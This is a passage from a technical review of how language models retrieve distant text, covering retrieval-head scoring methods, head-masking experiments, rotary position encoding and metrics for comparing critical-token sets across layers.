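Oskin did not remove any head, so the test shows only that the tokens the reader heads attend to correspond to the model's output. Other heads might do the same work, and the model might produce the same output without these 16. Researchers more often identify such heads by a retrieval score, which directly measures how often a head attends to a fact while the model copies it.

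### Shared words and descriptions

To test reads over longer distances, Oskin hid a seven-digit code under a name in a long text, along with three decoys in the same format. One version of the question used the name, and the other used a description that shared no content words with the passage, such as "the pet" when the text mentions a cat. The models used dense attention over the whole text.

| Question and distance of the code | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
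|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens back | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, 3,000 tokens back | 72% | 60% | 98% |
| Description, 20,000 tokens back | not tested | 17% | 75% |
| Description, 32,000 back (Mistral) or 128,000 back (Llama) | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Shared word, same long distance | 89% | 94% | 94% |

All three models found a distant passage by a shared word about nine times in ten, but almost never by a description. Larger models did better at 20,000 tokens but not at 128,000. Most entries are based on 81 or 82 questions, though the shared-word figure for Llama-3.1-8B is based on only 16. These are open models from 2023 and 2024, and the results don't show that newer models have the same limit.

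The models could often identify what a description referred to. When Oskin asked them to name the described thing first, correct answers rose from 9 to 56 out of 81 for Mistral-7B and from 13 to 61 out of 81 for Llama-3.1-8B. Writing the name gave the models a word that matched the distant passage.

Oskin hid the passage from Mistral-7B until a chosen point in the question. The model answered 75 of 81 questions correctly when the passage became visible one position before the name, and none when it became visible one position after. In a smaller test, hiding the passage again just before the model wrote the digits also made every answer wrong. The model therefore needed the passage both when it processed the name and when it copied the code, so recording attention only from the generated tokens would miss the first read.

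### Why distant matches tolerate a changed position

Rotary position encoding helps explain how a word match survives over such distances. Each head of Mistral-7B has 64 rotated pairs of entries, which Oskin calls planes. Plane i, counting from 0, turns by 10^(−6i/64) radians per token, so the fastest plane completes a circle in about six tokens and the slowest in about five million.

A plane's contribution to the dot product is proportional to cos(φ + rd), where φ is the angle between the query's and the key's entries before rotation, r is the plane's turning rate and d is the distance. At 10,000 tokens, the slowest plane has turned by less than one degree, so its contribution depends almost entirely on content. The fastest has made about 1,600 full turns, and moving the key by three tokens would roughly reverse the plane's contribution.

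Oskin counts a plane as usable while it has turned by less than about one radian. By that rule, 39 of the 64 planes are usable at a distance of 200 tokens, 21 at 10,000 and 15 at 32,000. In a test on one 8,000-token document, the 15 slowest planes contributed 59% of the score between queries and distant keys, compared with the 23% expected if all planes contributed equally.

Removing planes gives stronger evidence. When Oskin kept only the 15 slowest planes of every key more than 1,024 tokens back, Mistral-7B's prediction loss rose by just 0.03 nats, and the model still found every planted code. With only the 15 fastest planes, the loss rose by 6.85 nats and the model found none. The sinks' share of attention mass also fell from 46% to almost nothing, so the sinks depend on the slow planes too.

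A distant key can therefore move a long way without losing its match. Oskin changed the stored positions of keys in 25 ways, one of which put all distant keys at a single position. Mistral-7B found the code in all 7,500 trials, though these were easier than the earlier test because they had one code and no decoys. The tolerance ends somewhat beyond the 32,000-token context on which the model was trained. With the code moved to 60,000 tokens back, the model still found it 96% of the time, but at 100,000 tokens it did so only 21% of the time.

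Word order can survive when every distant key is given the same position, because the keys and values already encode some of it. Oskin's analysis of the weights suggests that heads in the first two layers encode it by attending to the previous token. With distant keys placed this way, Mistral-7B still correctly answered 75% of 40 questions about which of two distant mentions came first.

### How much distant text a prediction needs

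Other studies support the finding that most attention is local. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid all but the latest tokens of a text from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then gradually restored earlier text until the model confidently predicted the correct next token. In texts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80% of predictions needed at most the latest 96 tokens. The texts included government reports and meeting transcripts, so the pattern is not limited to novels.

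That figure covers only tokens that the models predicted correctly and confidently with the full text, which may leave out cases where distant information is hardest to use. It is also based only on the top prediction. When Vakilian and colleagues required the whole probability distribution to match the one produced with the full text, more predictions needed a longer context. Under their strictest setting, some needed nearly the full text.

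Attention weight can also overstate how much a passage matters. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Prefilling via Decoding-time Contribution Sparsity*, skipped part of the attention computation while models read 2,048-token articles. In half of the layers, queries at positions 512 to 1,024 attended only to the sinks and nearby text. Perplexity rose by 0.11 to 0.28 at positions 1,024 to 1,152, but by only 0.01 to 0.02 at the end of the article, although the skipped weights had not been small.

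Some tasks still depend heavily on distant attention. In experiments by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the RULER benchmark at 128,000 tokens fell from 78.1 to 3.3 when every layer could attend only to eight sink tokens and the latest 512 tokens while reading the prompt. Average prediction error mostly reflects tokens that nearby text can predict, so a study of distant attention needs tasks whose answers depend on distant text.

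## Finding the heads that retrieve distant text

In a needle test, the answer depends on one distant passage, so the test can show which heads retrieve that passage. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned this test into a detection method and coined the term "retrieval heads". Most later methods keep the same procedure but score heads differently.

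### The retrieval score

The procedure has five steps.

1. Write a question and a needle, a sentence that answers it and that the model cannot know from training.
2. Insert the needle at a chosen depth in a long, unrelated text and ask the model the question.
3. At each generation step, find the position where each head puts its highest attention weight.
4. Credit the head with one copied token if that position lies inside the needle and holds the very token the model produces at that step.
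5. Divide the number of copied tokens by the length of the needle, and average the result over many tests.

Suppose the needle is "The code for the north gate is 4812." and the tokeniser splits it into ten tokens, with "48" and "12" separate. The model repeats the sentence in ten generation steps. In seven of them, a head puts its highest weight on the matching token in the needle. In two, it attends most to the first token of the text, a sink. In the remaining step, it attends most to "gate" while the model writes "is". The head's score is 7/10, or 0.7. The step where it attends to "gate" doesn't count toward the score, even though "gate" is in the needle.

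Because the score uses only the highest weight, it can miss heads with strong sinks. A head that gives 0.5 of its weight to a sink and 0.4 to the correct token scores zero at that step, even though the correct token gets 80% of the weight outside the sink.

Wu and colleagues ran 600 tests per model, combining three pairs of question and needle, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten needle depths. They call a head a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1. A head can reach 0.1 by copying one token in ten in every test, or by copying the whole needle in one test out of ten. To separate these cases, they also measured how often a head copies at least one token. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on long texts, 12 heads did so in every test, and in Yi-6B-200K 36 did. Weaker heads responded only to certain phrases. With a needle about eating a sandwich in Dolores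 Park, some copied only the part about the sandwich and others only the part about the park.

### How many heads, and in which models

In every model that Wu and colleagues tested, 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73% scored exactly zero. In the conference version of the paper, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that only 0.1 to 0.8% of heads scored above 0.5, meaning that they copied most of the needle.

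The number of retrieval heads found depends on the test. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, searched four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found 42 retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B, 47 in Llama-3.1-8B, 59 in Qwen2.5-7B and 87 in OLMo-2-7B, or 4 to 9% of each model's heads. With other sets of text lengths, the count for OLMo-2-7B ranged from 81 to 95. Bayram used a faster score that checks only whether the head's highest weight falls anywhere on the needle when the answer begins. A repeat of the search with a copy score gave lists whose Jaccard index with the originals (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was 0.47 for OLMo and 0.22 for Qwen. If the two lists are equally long, they share about two thirds of their heads for OLMo and one third for Qwen.

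Models derived from the same base model keep largely the same retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues compared the scores of all heads in each base model with those in a derived model. The correlation was 0.84 after further training on long texts, 0.87 after chat training and 0.91 after conversion to a mixture-of-experts model, which splits its feed-forward parts into several alternatives. Researchers studying a fine-tuned model can therefore reasonably start from the base model's list of retrieval heads.

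Between model families the correlations were close to zero, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different pretraining. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 19 of layer 16 in one model has no reason to match head 19 of layer 16 in another. We would therefore expect a near-zero correlation even if both models had equally many retrieval heads in equivalent places.

### Masking heads

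Researchers test whether a model needs its retrieval heads by masking (disabling) them while the model runs and comparing the loss in performance with the loss from masking the same number of other heads.

Masking the 20 highest-scoring heads in the long-context version of Llama-2-7B gave a needle score of 63.6, compared with 94.7 for masking 20 random heads. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of all heads, every model tested scored below 50. When the strongest heads were masked, the models often recalled only part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. With more heads masked, they invented fluent but wrong answers.

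Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on questions about recent news articles. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from about 56 to 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads masked and to 32.3 with 100. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, accuracy fell from 45.1% to 22.1% with 50 masked and to 2.0% with 100. However, masking 100 random heads lowered accuracy to 21.3%, so a large part of the loss on reasoning tasks comes from removing that many heads of any kind.

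Masking a head is easy to get wrong. An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code meant to mask one head by setting a slice of the layer's output to zero after this mixing, which removed part of every head's contribution. On a copying task with GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the faulty and correct methods gave almost unrelated results (a correlation of 0.06), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

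How a head is disabled also matters. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), a study of models that read images, points out that masking a head's query changes where it attends but can leave it producing an output, so removing the output is a stricter test. Setting the output to zero gives later layers an input they never received in training, and replacing it with the head's average output is less disruptive.

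Huang also recommends measuring the probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy. GPT-2 small copied correctly 99.5% of the time, so masking heads could make it much less confident without changing any of its answers. Needle tests have the same problem, since many models start near 100%. Like Oskin, Huang chose heads on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Masking the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 nats, against 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. This was strong evidence that the heads mattered for copying, but the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and a larger rerun weakened it further.

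### Scoring attention from the question

The copy score credits a head only when the model repeats a token word for word, so it can miss heads that find a passage the model then paraphrases or reasons about. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score the attention that goes from the question to the relevant passage. For a question with |q| tokens and a relevant passage P, the score of head h is

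S(h) = (1/|q|) Σᵢ Σⱼ a(h, i, j)

where i runs over the tokens of the question, j runs over the tokens of P, and a(h, i, j) is the attention weight that head h gives to token j when it processes token i. If a question has two tokens and a head puts 0.3 and 0.1 of its weight on the passage, its score is 0.2. The researcher needs to know which passage is relevant but doesn't need the answer, and the model doesn't have to generate anything.

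The method also uses ordinary long texts instead of artificial needles, so the heads must distinguish the relevant passage from plausible alternatives. Zhang, Yin and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories to find their heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Only 8 of the 32 highest-scoring heads were also among the 32 with the highest copy scores, while the two top-64 lists shared 32 heads. Random lists would share about 1 and 4 heads respectively, so the two methods find related but clearly different heads.

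When Zhang, Yin and colleagues masked the 32 query-focused heads, the model failed almost completely on needle tests. Masking the 32 heads with the highest copy scores hurt performance much less, even though copy scores are measured on needle tests and the query-focused heads were found using a different task.

The likely reason is that the copy score measures heads while the model generates the answer, whereas the query-focused score measures them while it processes the question. In Oskin's test with the hidden code, Mistral-7B needed the passage at both stages. If a head fails to locate the passage while the model processes the question, a copying head may later have nothing to guide it, so masking either group can break the same task.

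In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that attention heads can often find an answer in a long text using queries computed from the question alone. They first computed the text's keys in separate chunks of 4,096 tokens, without any question. Then they ran the model on the question by itself, compared its queries with the stored keys, and ranked all heads by the weight they put on the answer. The 2,048 tokens that the best 16 heads of Llama-3.1-8B selected from a 128,000-token text contained the answer for 80.9% of questions, compared with 69.3% for BM25, a standard search method based on shared words.

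These heads work mainly by matching tokens. On random sequences repeated twice, their average score for induction (attention to the token after an earlier copy of the current one) was 0.195, against 0.023 for the other heads. They are therefore weak at following chains of evidence. In a task where the value of one variable passes to the next through five statements, the heads found the first statement, which shares the value in the question, but never all five. When Ma and colleagues gave the model all five statements directly, it could combine them, and its score at 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8.

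### Scoring what a head adds to the answer

Attention weights show where a head reads, but its output also depends on the values at those positions. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "Yuki", in a text that says where Yuki lives by mentioning the Eiffel Tower. One head gives 0.30 of its weight to "Eiffel Tower" but adds nothing that favours "Yuki". Another gives it only 0.08 but pushes the model strongly towards "Yuki", so a score based on attention would choose the first head even though the second contributes more to the answer.

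Their score uses the fact that a model ranks possible next tokens by comparing its final vector with one learned vector per token. The contribution of earlier token j to the answer y through one head is

φ(j) = a(j) · u(y) · W v(j)

where a(j) is the attention weight, v(j) the value, W the matrix that turns the head's output into a full-length vector, and u(y) the learned vector for the answer. The score adds up φ over the needle and subtracts the contribution from an equal length of other text, averaged over all positions outside the needle. It measures only a head's direct effect on the answer, so it may undervalue heads whose output matters only after later layers have processed it.

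Gema and colleagues tested this on NoLiMa, a set of needle tests whose questions share no key words with the needle, using texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With no heads masked, Qwen3-8B had a ROUGE-L score, which compares the order of words in the answer with that in a reference answer, of 0.401. Masking 50 heads chosen by their method lowered the score to 0.000, while masking 50 heads chosen by copy score on ordinary needle tests lowered it to 0.292. Only two of their ten highest-scoring heads on this model were also in the top ten from activation patching, a separate test of each head's causal effect, so they treat their list as a group of heads that matter together.

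This test could be circular, because removing heads that raise the correct answer's score will lower that score whether or not they retrieve anything. To check this, Gema and colleagues masked heads that also contributed strongly to the correct answer but drew on text outside the needle. The results stayed close to normal. With the selected heads masked, the model could also still answer general knowledge questions and do simple arithmetic.

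Including the head's output in the score helped in only some models. Gema and colleagues tested their full score against a version that kept the comparison with other text but used only attention weights. Masking the heads chosen by the full score did more damage in three of six models, and the two versions were comparable in two. In Gemma-3-27B, masking the 20 heads chosen by the attention-only version did more damage, leaving a ROUGE-L of 0.118, against 0.369 for the full score.

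### Comparing the methods

| Study, model and test | Heads masked | Normal score | Selected heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayram, OLMo-2-7B, needle test | 87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, mixed retrieval tasks | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| Ma and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, mixed retrieval tasks | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 |
| Gema and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, NoLiMa | 50 | 0.401 | 0.000 | 0.358 or more |

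All of these comparisons show a large gap between selected and random heads. Ma and colleagues used the strictest control, drawing their random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, 23 times for sets of 16 and ten times for sets of 64. The table gives the median. Masking 64 random heads caused a 34-point drop, which again shows that removing many heads does general damage.

The lists of heads agree much less than the masking results do, and the methods place the heads in different parts of the network. Gema and colleagues found most of their heads in the late layers of the Qwen3 models. The two best heads that Ma and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are both in layer 2, and Oskin's reader heads are in the middle layers of Mistral-7B.

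Retrieval probably takes several stages, in which some heads match words, others locate the passage and others copy its content. Masking the heads for one necessary stage is enough to make the model fail, so a failure does not show that a list of heads is complete or that the heads on it copy the answer. Query-focused heads are a better starting point than copy heads for studying which passages a model uses, but the copy score is a more direct way to study which passage supplied a particular word or number.

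### Training, amplifying and widening retrieval heads

If these heads matter, strengthening them should improve long-context results. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tested this by generating two answers to each instruction, one with the normal model and one with its retrieval heads masked. They then trained the model to prefer the normal answers. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, rose from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens.

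The same training with randomly chosen non-retrieval heads masked reached 47.19, so about 1.5 points of the 2.3-point gain are specific to retrieval heads. The gain was largest in tasks such as writing with citations, where the score rose from 3.09 to 5.25. The score for simple recall was already 95 and hardly changed. In Qwen3-8B, where retrieval scores are less concentrated in a few heads, the gain at 128,000 tokens was 0.89 points, and masking random heads worked slightly better.

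*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the heads' effect without training. At each generation step, it runs part of the model, averages the attention of the query-focused heads, and selects the tokens that together hold 95 or 97.5% of that attention, up to 8,192 tokens. It then runs the full model and adds log β, with β above 1, to the scores of those tokens in every head, which multiplies their weights by β before the softmax normalizes them. On some tests at 128,000 tokens, this raised Qwen3-8B's score by up to 25% in relative terms.

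The reason for this design is how retrieval heads behave as texts grow. Ye and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to follow a path through a list of links, which requires finding a new link at each step. Accuracy per step fell from over 90% to about 20% at 32,000 tokens. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the correct link in the top 5% by attention, but their total weight on it fell sharply because the softmax divided their weight among more competing tokens. A list of top tokens could therefore look unchanged even as the model becomes much less able to use them.

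Head size also affects retrieval. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) compares models with the same number of parameters but different numbers of heads. At 3 billion parameters, the model with 32 heads of 128 entries per layer scored an average of 35.9 on RULER, and the model with 8 heads of 512 entries scored 50.9. That comparison used only one training run per design. At 0.6 billion parameters, with three runs per design, models with larger heads also scored higher, at 41.2 compared with 31.3, but scores varied widely between runs.

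The small models had a similar number of retrieval heads whether their heads were narrow (about 7 of 96) or wide (about 6 of 24), counting only heads that can attend to the whole text. The share of retrieval heads therefore rose from 7% to 26%, so the usual figure of about 5% depends on how many heads the designer chose. Tokui and colleagues also found that most of the retrieval heads were already present before any training on long texts, in line with Wu and colleagues' comparison of base and derived models. More retrieval heads can't explain the better scores of the models with wide heads, and part of their advantage lies outside attention. When all attention matrices were frozen during long-context training, these models still improved by 7.4 points, while those with narrow heads did not improve.

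### Whether the same heads retrieve at every step

An average over 600 tests can hide large changes from one generated token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the copy rule to each generation step separately. A head is active at a step if its highest attention weight falls on a needle token identical to the one the model generates. The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random 36-character identifier, which could not have been in any model's training data.

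| Model | Active heads per step (mean ± standard deviation) | Heads active at least once | Jaccard index, adjacent steps | Jaccard index with the fixed top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 ± 7.7 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 ± 6.2 | 149 of 672 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 ± 10.4 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 ± 5.5 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
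| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 ± 7.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The fixed top 20 are the heads with the highest average copy scores. Lin and colleagues conclude from the low values in the last column that a fixed list misses most of the heads that retrieve at a given step. When they extended the list to 50 and 100 heads, its Jaccard index with Llama-3.1-8B's active heads fell to 0.21 and 0.12. They think this rules out the active heads rotating within a somewhat larger fixed pool.

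If 13 heads are active and all of them are on a list of 20, the Jaccard index reaches its maximum of 13/20, or 0.65. Variation in the number of active heads lowers this maximum. With a list of 100, the maximum is 0.13, so the measured 0.12 is almost as high as possible.

The published figures even give a lower limit on how many active heads are on each list. The number of heads in either set is at least the length k of the fixed list, so the number they share is at least k times the Jaccard index. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose unrounded average is 12.97 active heads, this gives:

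| Length of the fixed list | Highest possible Jaccard index | Measured | Active heads on the list, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.351 | at least 7.0 of 13 (54%) |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.211 | at least 10.5 of 13 (81%) |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.124 | at least 12.4 of 13 (95%) |

A fixed tenth of the heads therefore contains nearly all the active ones. The same calculation for lists of 100 gives at least 89% for Qwen3-8B and at least 98% for the other three models. At least 138 of the 238 heads are outside the top 100, but together they account for at most 5% of all activations. Some of these activations may be accidental, because the identifier consists of short strings of digits and letters that can repeat within the needle. The number of heads that are active at least once also grows with the number of steps recorded.

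The change between adjacent steps is better supported. If two steps each have 13 active heads, a Jaccard index of 0.28 means that they share about six. Part of this turnover comes from the varying number of active heads, because the index for a step with 5 and a step with 21 cannot exceed 0.24, even if all 5 remain active. The yes-or-no rule for counting a head as active also adds to the turnover. A head counts as active if it gives 0.41 of its weight to the needle and 0.40 to a sink, but not if those weights are swapped, although its behaviour has hardly changed. These effects are unlikely to explain all the turnover, as Wu and colleagues had already found heads that respond only to certain phrases.

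Lin and colleagues also argue that other heads cannot replace the active heads at each step. They ran the model once to find the active heads, discarded the token, masked those heads and reran the step. This damaged retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B far more than masking the same average number of top fixed heads or random heads. In a separate test at 5,000 tokens, they masked increasing numbers of active heads. Other heads, including several of the fixed top 20, became active in their place, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time 20 were masked.

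This comparison is biased against the fixed list. The first run selects the heads that attended to the correct token at that step, so the selection already uses the outcome being tested. The fixed heads are chosen from averages, and some are inactive at any given step, so masking them removes less. The two runs also mask the same number of heads only on average. A step with 25 active heads loses all 25 in the first run and about 13 in the other. The experiment shows that the model depends on the heads attending to the answer at that moment, but not that these heads have a role a fixed pool could not fill. To show that, Lin and colleagues would need to choose the heads without seeing the step's result, for example from the preceding steps, and compare them with a fixed list of 50 or 100.

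In a practical test from the same paper, a small network predicted the five most active heads from the model's internal state, and the model then answered questions using only the passages those heads attended to. Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.6% of questions exactly right with predicted heads and 39.8% with five fixed ones. With 10 or 20 heads, the advantage shrank to one percentage point or less. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better, at 42.8% against 38.4%, and in the other three models the predicted heads led by 0.6 to 1.6 points. If choosing heads afresh at each step were essential, the gains should be larger and more consistent.

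A list of 20 heads is too short for recording attention, since it can miss up to 46% of the heads that copy a given token in Llama-3.1-8B. A list of about 100 is enough for this kind of copying, and a researcher needs to find it only once per model. Identifying which of those 100 are active requires recording each step. These figures all describe a model copying a random identifier. Lin and colleagues saw similar changes in the active heads on questions that combine several facts, but they did not report how many of those heads a fixed list would contain.

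## Choosing the critical tokens and a measure of agreement

The measured agreement between layers, heads or generation steps depends strongly on which tokens a researcher counts as critical and how they score agreement between two sets of them. In *LongCat Sparse Attention*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers of a Meituan model shared 57% of their top tokens, while on the same layers and texts, one layer's top tokens held 93% of the next layer's attention mass.

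### How many tokens to keep

The simplest rule keeps a fixed number of tokens, k. Yang et al. and Deshmukh et al. used k = 256 to compare layers, and DeepSeek's indexers select 2,048 tokens. Sets of equal size are easy to compare, but the same k covers a smaller share of the attention in a longer text. Dai, Quan and Taha (2026), in *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers*, measured this on books with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model with dense attention. In each layer, they summed the attention weights across all heads and took the 2,048 tokens with the highest sums. These tokens held 96.6% of the attention mass in texts of 8,192 tokens, 91.4% at 16,384 and 88.9% at 32,768.

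The share left out affects the model's predictions. When the model attended to only those 2,048 tokens in each layer, its perplexity rose by 0.18% at the shortest length and 1.03% at the longest. With 512 tokens, it rose by 1.51% and 6.64%. So at 32,768 tokens, two layers could agree perfectly on their top 512 and still differ on other tokens that the model uses.

Setting k as a percentage of the tokens lets it grow with the text. Jo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Sparse Attention*, compared the top 1% of tokens in each layer, which is 41 tokens in a text of 4,096 and 1,311 in a text of 131,072. Deshmukh and colleagues' system keeps 10% of the tokens, with a minimum of 128 unless the text is shorter. But they used k = 64 when measuring similarity to decide which layers should select tokens, so their published similarity scores describe smaller sets than the system uses on long texts.

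Another rule keeps the fewest tokens that reach a chosen share of the attention mass, such as 95%, so the set is small where attention is concentrated and large where it is spread out. Jo and colleagues' system works this way. It sums the attention from a few recent queries across all heads and, for Llama-3.1-8B, discards the lowest-ranked tokens until those tokens hold 0.5% of the mass. Every head keeps the same number of tokens but chooses its own.

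This rule suits a system that has to save time, but it makes layers harder to compare because their sets differ in size. If one layer needs 1,000 tokens and another needs 250, for example, their Jaccard index can't exceed 0.25. A fixed k makes comparisons between layers easier to interpret, provided the study also reports how much of the mass those k tokens hold.

### One set per head or one per layer

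Heads in the same layer rank tokens differently, as Jo and colleagues found in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing a separate set of critical tokens for each head preserves these differences, but head numbering is arbitrary, so a study must also decide which heads to compare across layers. Deshmukh and colleagues paired each head with the most similar head in the earlier layer, and several heads could be matched to the same one. Picking the best match raises the measured agreement, so a study should choose the pairs on one group of texts and measure agreement on another.

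The alternative is to average the weights over all heads of a layer and take one set. This can hide a token that only one head uses, but only if that head gives it a weight below H/k, where H is the number of heads in the layer. A token with a weight of at least H/k in one head has an average weight of at least 1/k, and at most k tokens can reach that average because the averaged weights sum to 1. With 128 heads and k = 2,048, the threshold is 0.06. With 32 heads, it is 0.13 for k = 256 and 0.5 for k = 64, so a small k can miss a token that receives almost half of one head's attention.

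The averaging across heads has to come after the softmax, because averaging raw scores can lower the ranking of tokens that few heads use. Averaging raw scores ranks tokens by the geometric mean of their weights, which is low if any one weight is close to zero. Suppose one of eight heads gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the other seven give it 0.0001, while all eight give a second token 0.01. The first token ranks well ahead by ordinary average (0.11 against 0.01) but far behind by geometric mean (0.0003 against 0.01), so averaging raw scores would miss a token that only one head retrieves.

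Deshmukh and colleagues compared averaging before and after the softmax, with each group of queries keeping 10% of the tokens. Only averaging after the softmax kept accuracy steady as the groups grew. Bai and colleagues also average after the softmax, and DeepSeek trains its indexers on a sum of post-softmax scores, which ranks tokens the same way as an average.

### Weight and contribution

As the Eiffel Tower example showed, a head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that tokens with low weights in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2 to the output, which is twice as long as what a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1 would add.

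Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed ranking tokens by the length of the vector that each one adds:

n(j) = ‖a(j) · f(j)‖ = a(j) · ‖f(j)‖

Here a(j) is the attention weight of token j, and f(j) is its value vector after the layer's output matrix has mapped it to the model's full dimension. This measure is called norm-weighted attention, where "norm" means a vector's length. In BERT, an older model that attends to the words on both sides of each word, heads put large weights on commas, full stops and the marker that separates two paragraphs, but the norm-weighted values of these tokens were small. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words it was −0.06. Within a head, vector lengths typically varied by only about 22% around their average, so norm-weighting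 should mostly affect sinks, punctuation and tokens near the cut-off for the top k.

Direction matters too, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include it by defining a token's contribution as

c(j) = a(j) · (‖f(j)‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, f(j))

where o is the output vector and the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. The contributions to one output sum to 1, and some can be negative. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution for tokens after the first, and only 8% for the first token. Weight multiplied by vector length explained 58% and 16%.

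These percentages partly follow from the definition, since weight is one of the factors in c(j). A removal test by Cunningham and Muça Cirone gives independent evidence. They ranked tokens by each measure, deleted the value vectors of the highest or lowest ones, and recorded the change in perplexity. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, contributions best identified the tokens that mattered, followed by norm-weighted attention and then raw weights. The texts had at most 512 tokens and the main test left sinks in place, so the size of the difference in a long document is unknown.

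Norm-weighting takes little extra storage because the researcher saves the vectors' lengths only once. For 1,024 heads and 100,000 tokens, the lengths take as much space as the weights from a single generation step. But the researcher has to rank the tokens before trimming the record, because the 256 highest weights may not include a token with a modest weight and a long vector. Contributions take more work to compute because the output vector changes at every step.

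The right ranking depends on the claim. Indexers learn to predict attention weights, and most published comparisons of layers rank tokens by weight, so a study meant to be comparable with that work should do the same. Supporting a claim about which passages shaped a sentence requires at least norm-weighted attention.

### Overlap, Jaccard index and mass coverage

Let A and B be the top-k sets of two layers for the same query. The overlap is the share of one set that is also in the other:

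overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

where |A ∩ B| is the number of tokens in both sets. Some papers call the same quantity recall, usually when one set comes from an indexer and the other from dense attention. The Jaccard index, already used for lists of heads, is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the sets share m tokens, the union has 2k − m, so J = m/(2k − m). Solving for m/k gives

overlap = 2J / (1 + J)

Dilbaz and colleagues found a Jaccard index of about 0.25 for consecutive layers of GLM-5, so each layer shares about 40% of its critical tokens with the other, not 25%.

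The conversion is exact for a single pair of sets, but it usually overestimates the average overlap when applied to an average Jaccard index. If two layers agree completely on one query and not at all on another, the average Jaccard index and the average overlap are both 0.5, but the formula converts 0.5 to 0.67. The error is smaller when the index varies less between queries. For example, indexes of 0.2 and 0.4 average 0.30, which converts to 0.46, while the true average overlap is 0.45.

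Mass coverage measures how much of layer B's attention falls on the tokens that layer A chose. Deshmukh and colleagues define it as

coverage = Σ p(i) over A / Σ p(i) over B

where p(i) is layer B's weight for token i, averaged over its heads. The denominator is the most that any k tokens could capture, so a coverage of 1 means that A's tokens serve layer B as well as its own. Zan and colleagues instead describe their 93% as a share of the layer's total mass. That version gives lower numbers, because a layer's own top k holds less than all the mass.

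Unlike the other two measures, coverage gives more credit for heavily weighted tokens, which often better reflects how much each token affects the model's output. With a context of 32,768 tokens, an indexer trained by Dai and colleagues missed 27% of the 2,048 tokens that dense attention ranked highest, yet perplexity rose by only about 1.2%, barely more than when exactly those 2,048 tokens were used. Most of the missed tokens presumably had weights close to the cut-off.

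Coverage can also be high when a decisive token is missing, because such a token can have a small weight. Ye and colleagues, for instance, saw the weight on a link that the model had to find fall sharply as the text grew. Two layers could have a coverage of 0.98 even though one of them lacks the only passage that answers the question.

The study must also choose how to combine coverage across queries. If coverage is 0.98 for 99 queries and 0.20 for one, the mean is 0.97 and the minimum is 0.20. Deshmukh and colleagues report the mean in their published comparison of layers. They used the minimum within each prompt to choose which layers should select tokens, and found that this gave more robust choices.

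### Agreement that any two sets would show

Two sets of k tokens chosen at random from N have an expected overlap of k/N.

| Tokens kept | Tokens in the text | Expected overlap of random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100,000 | 0.26% |
| 256 | 2,300 | 11% |
| 2,048 | 131,072 | 1.6% |
| 2,048 | 32,768 | 6.3% |
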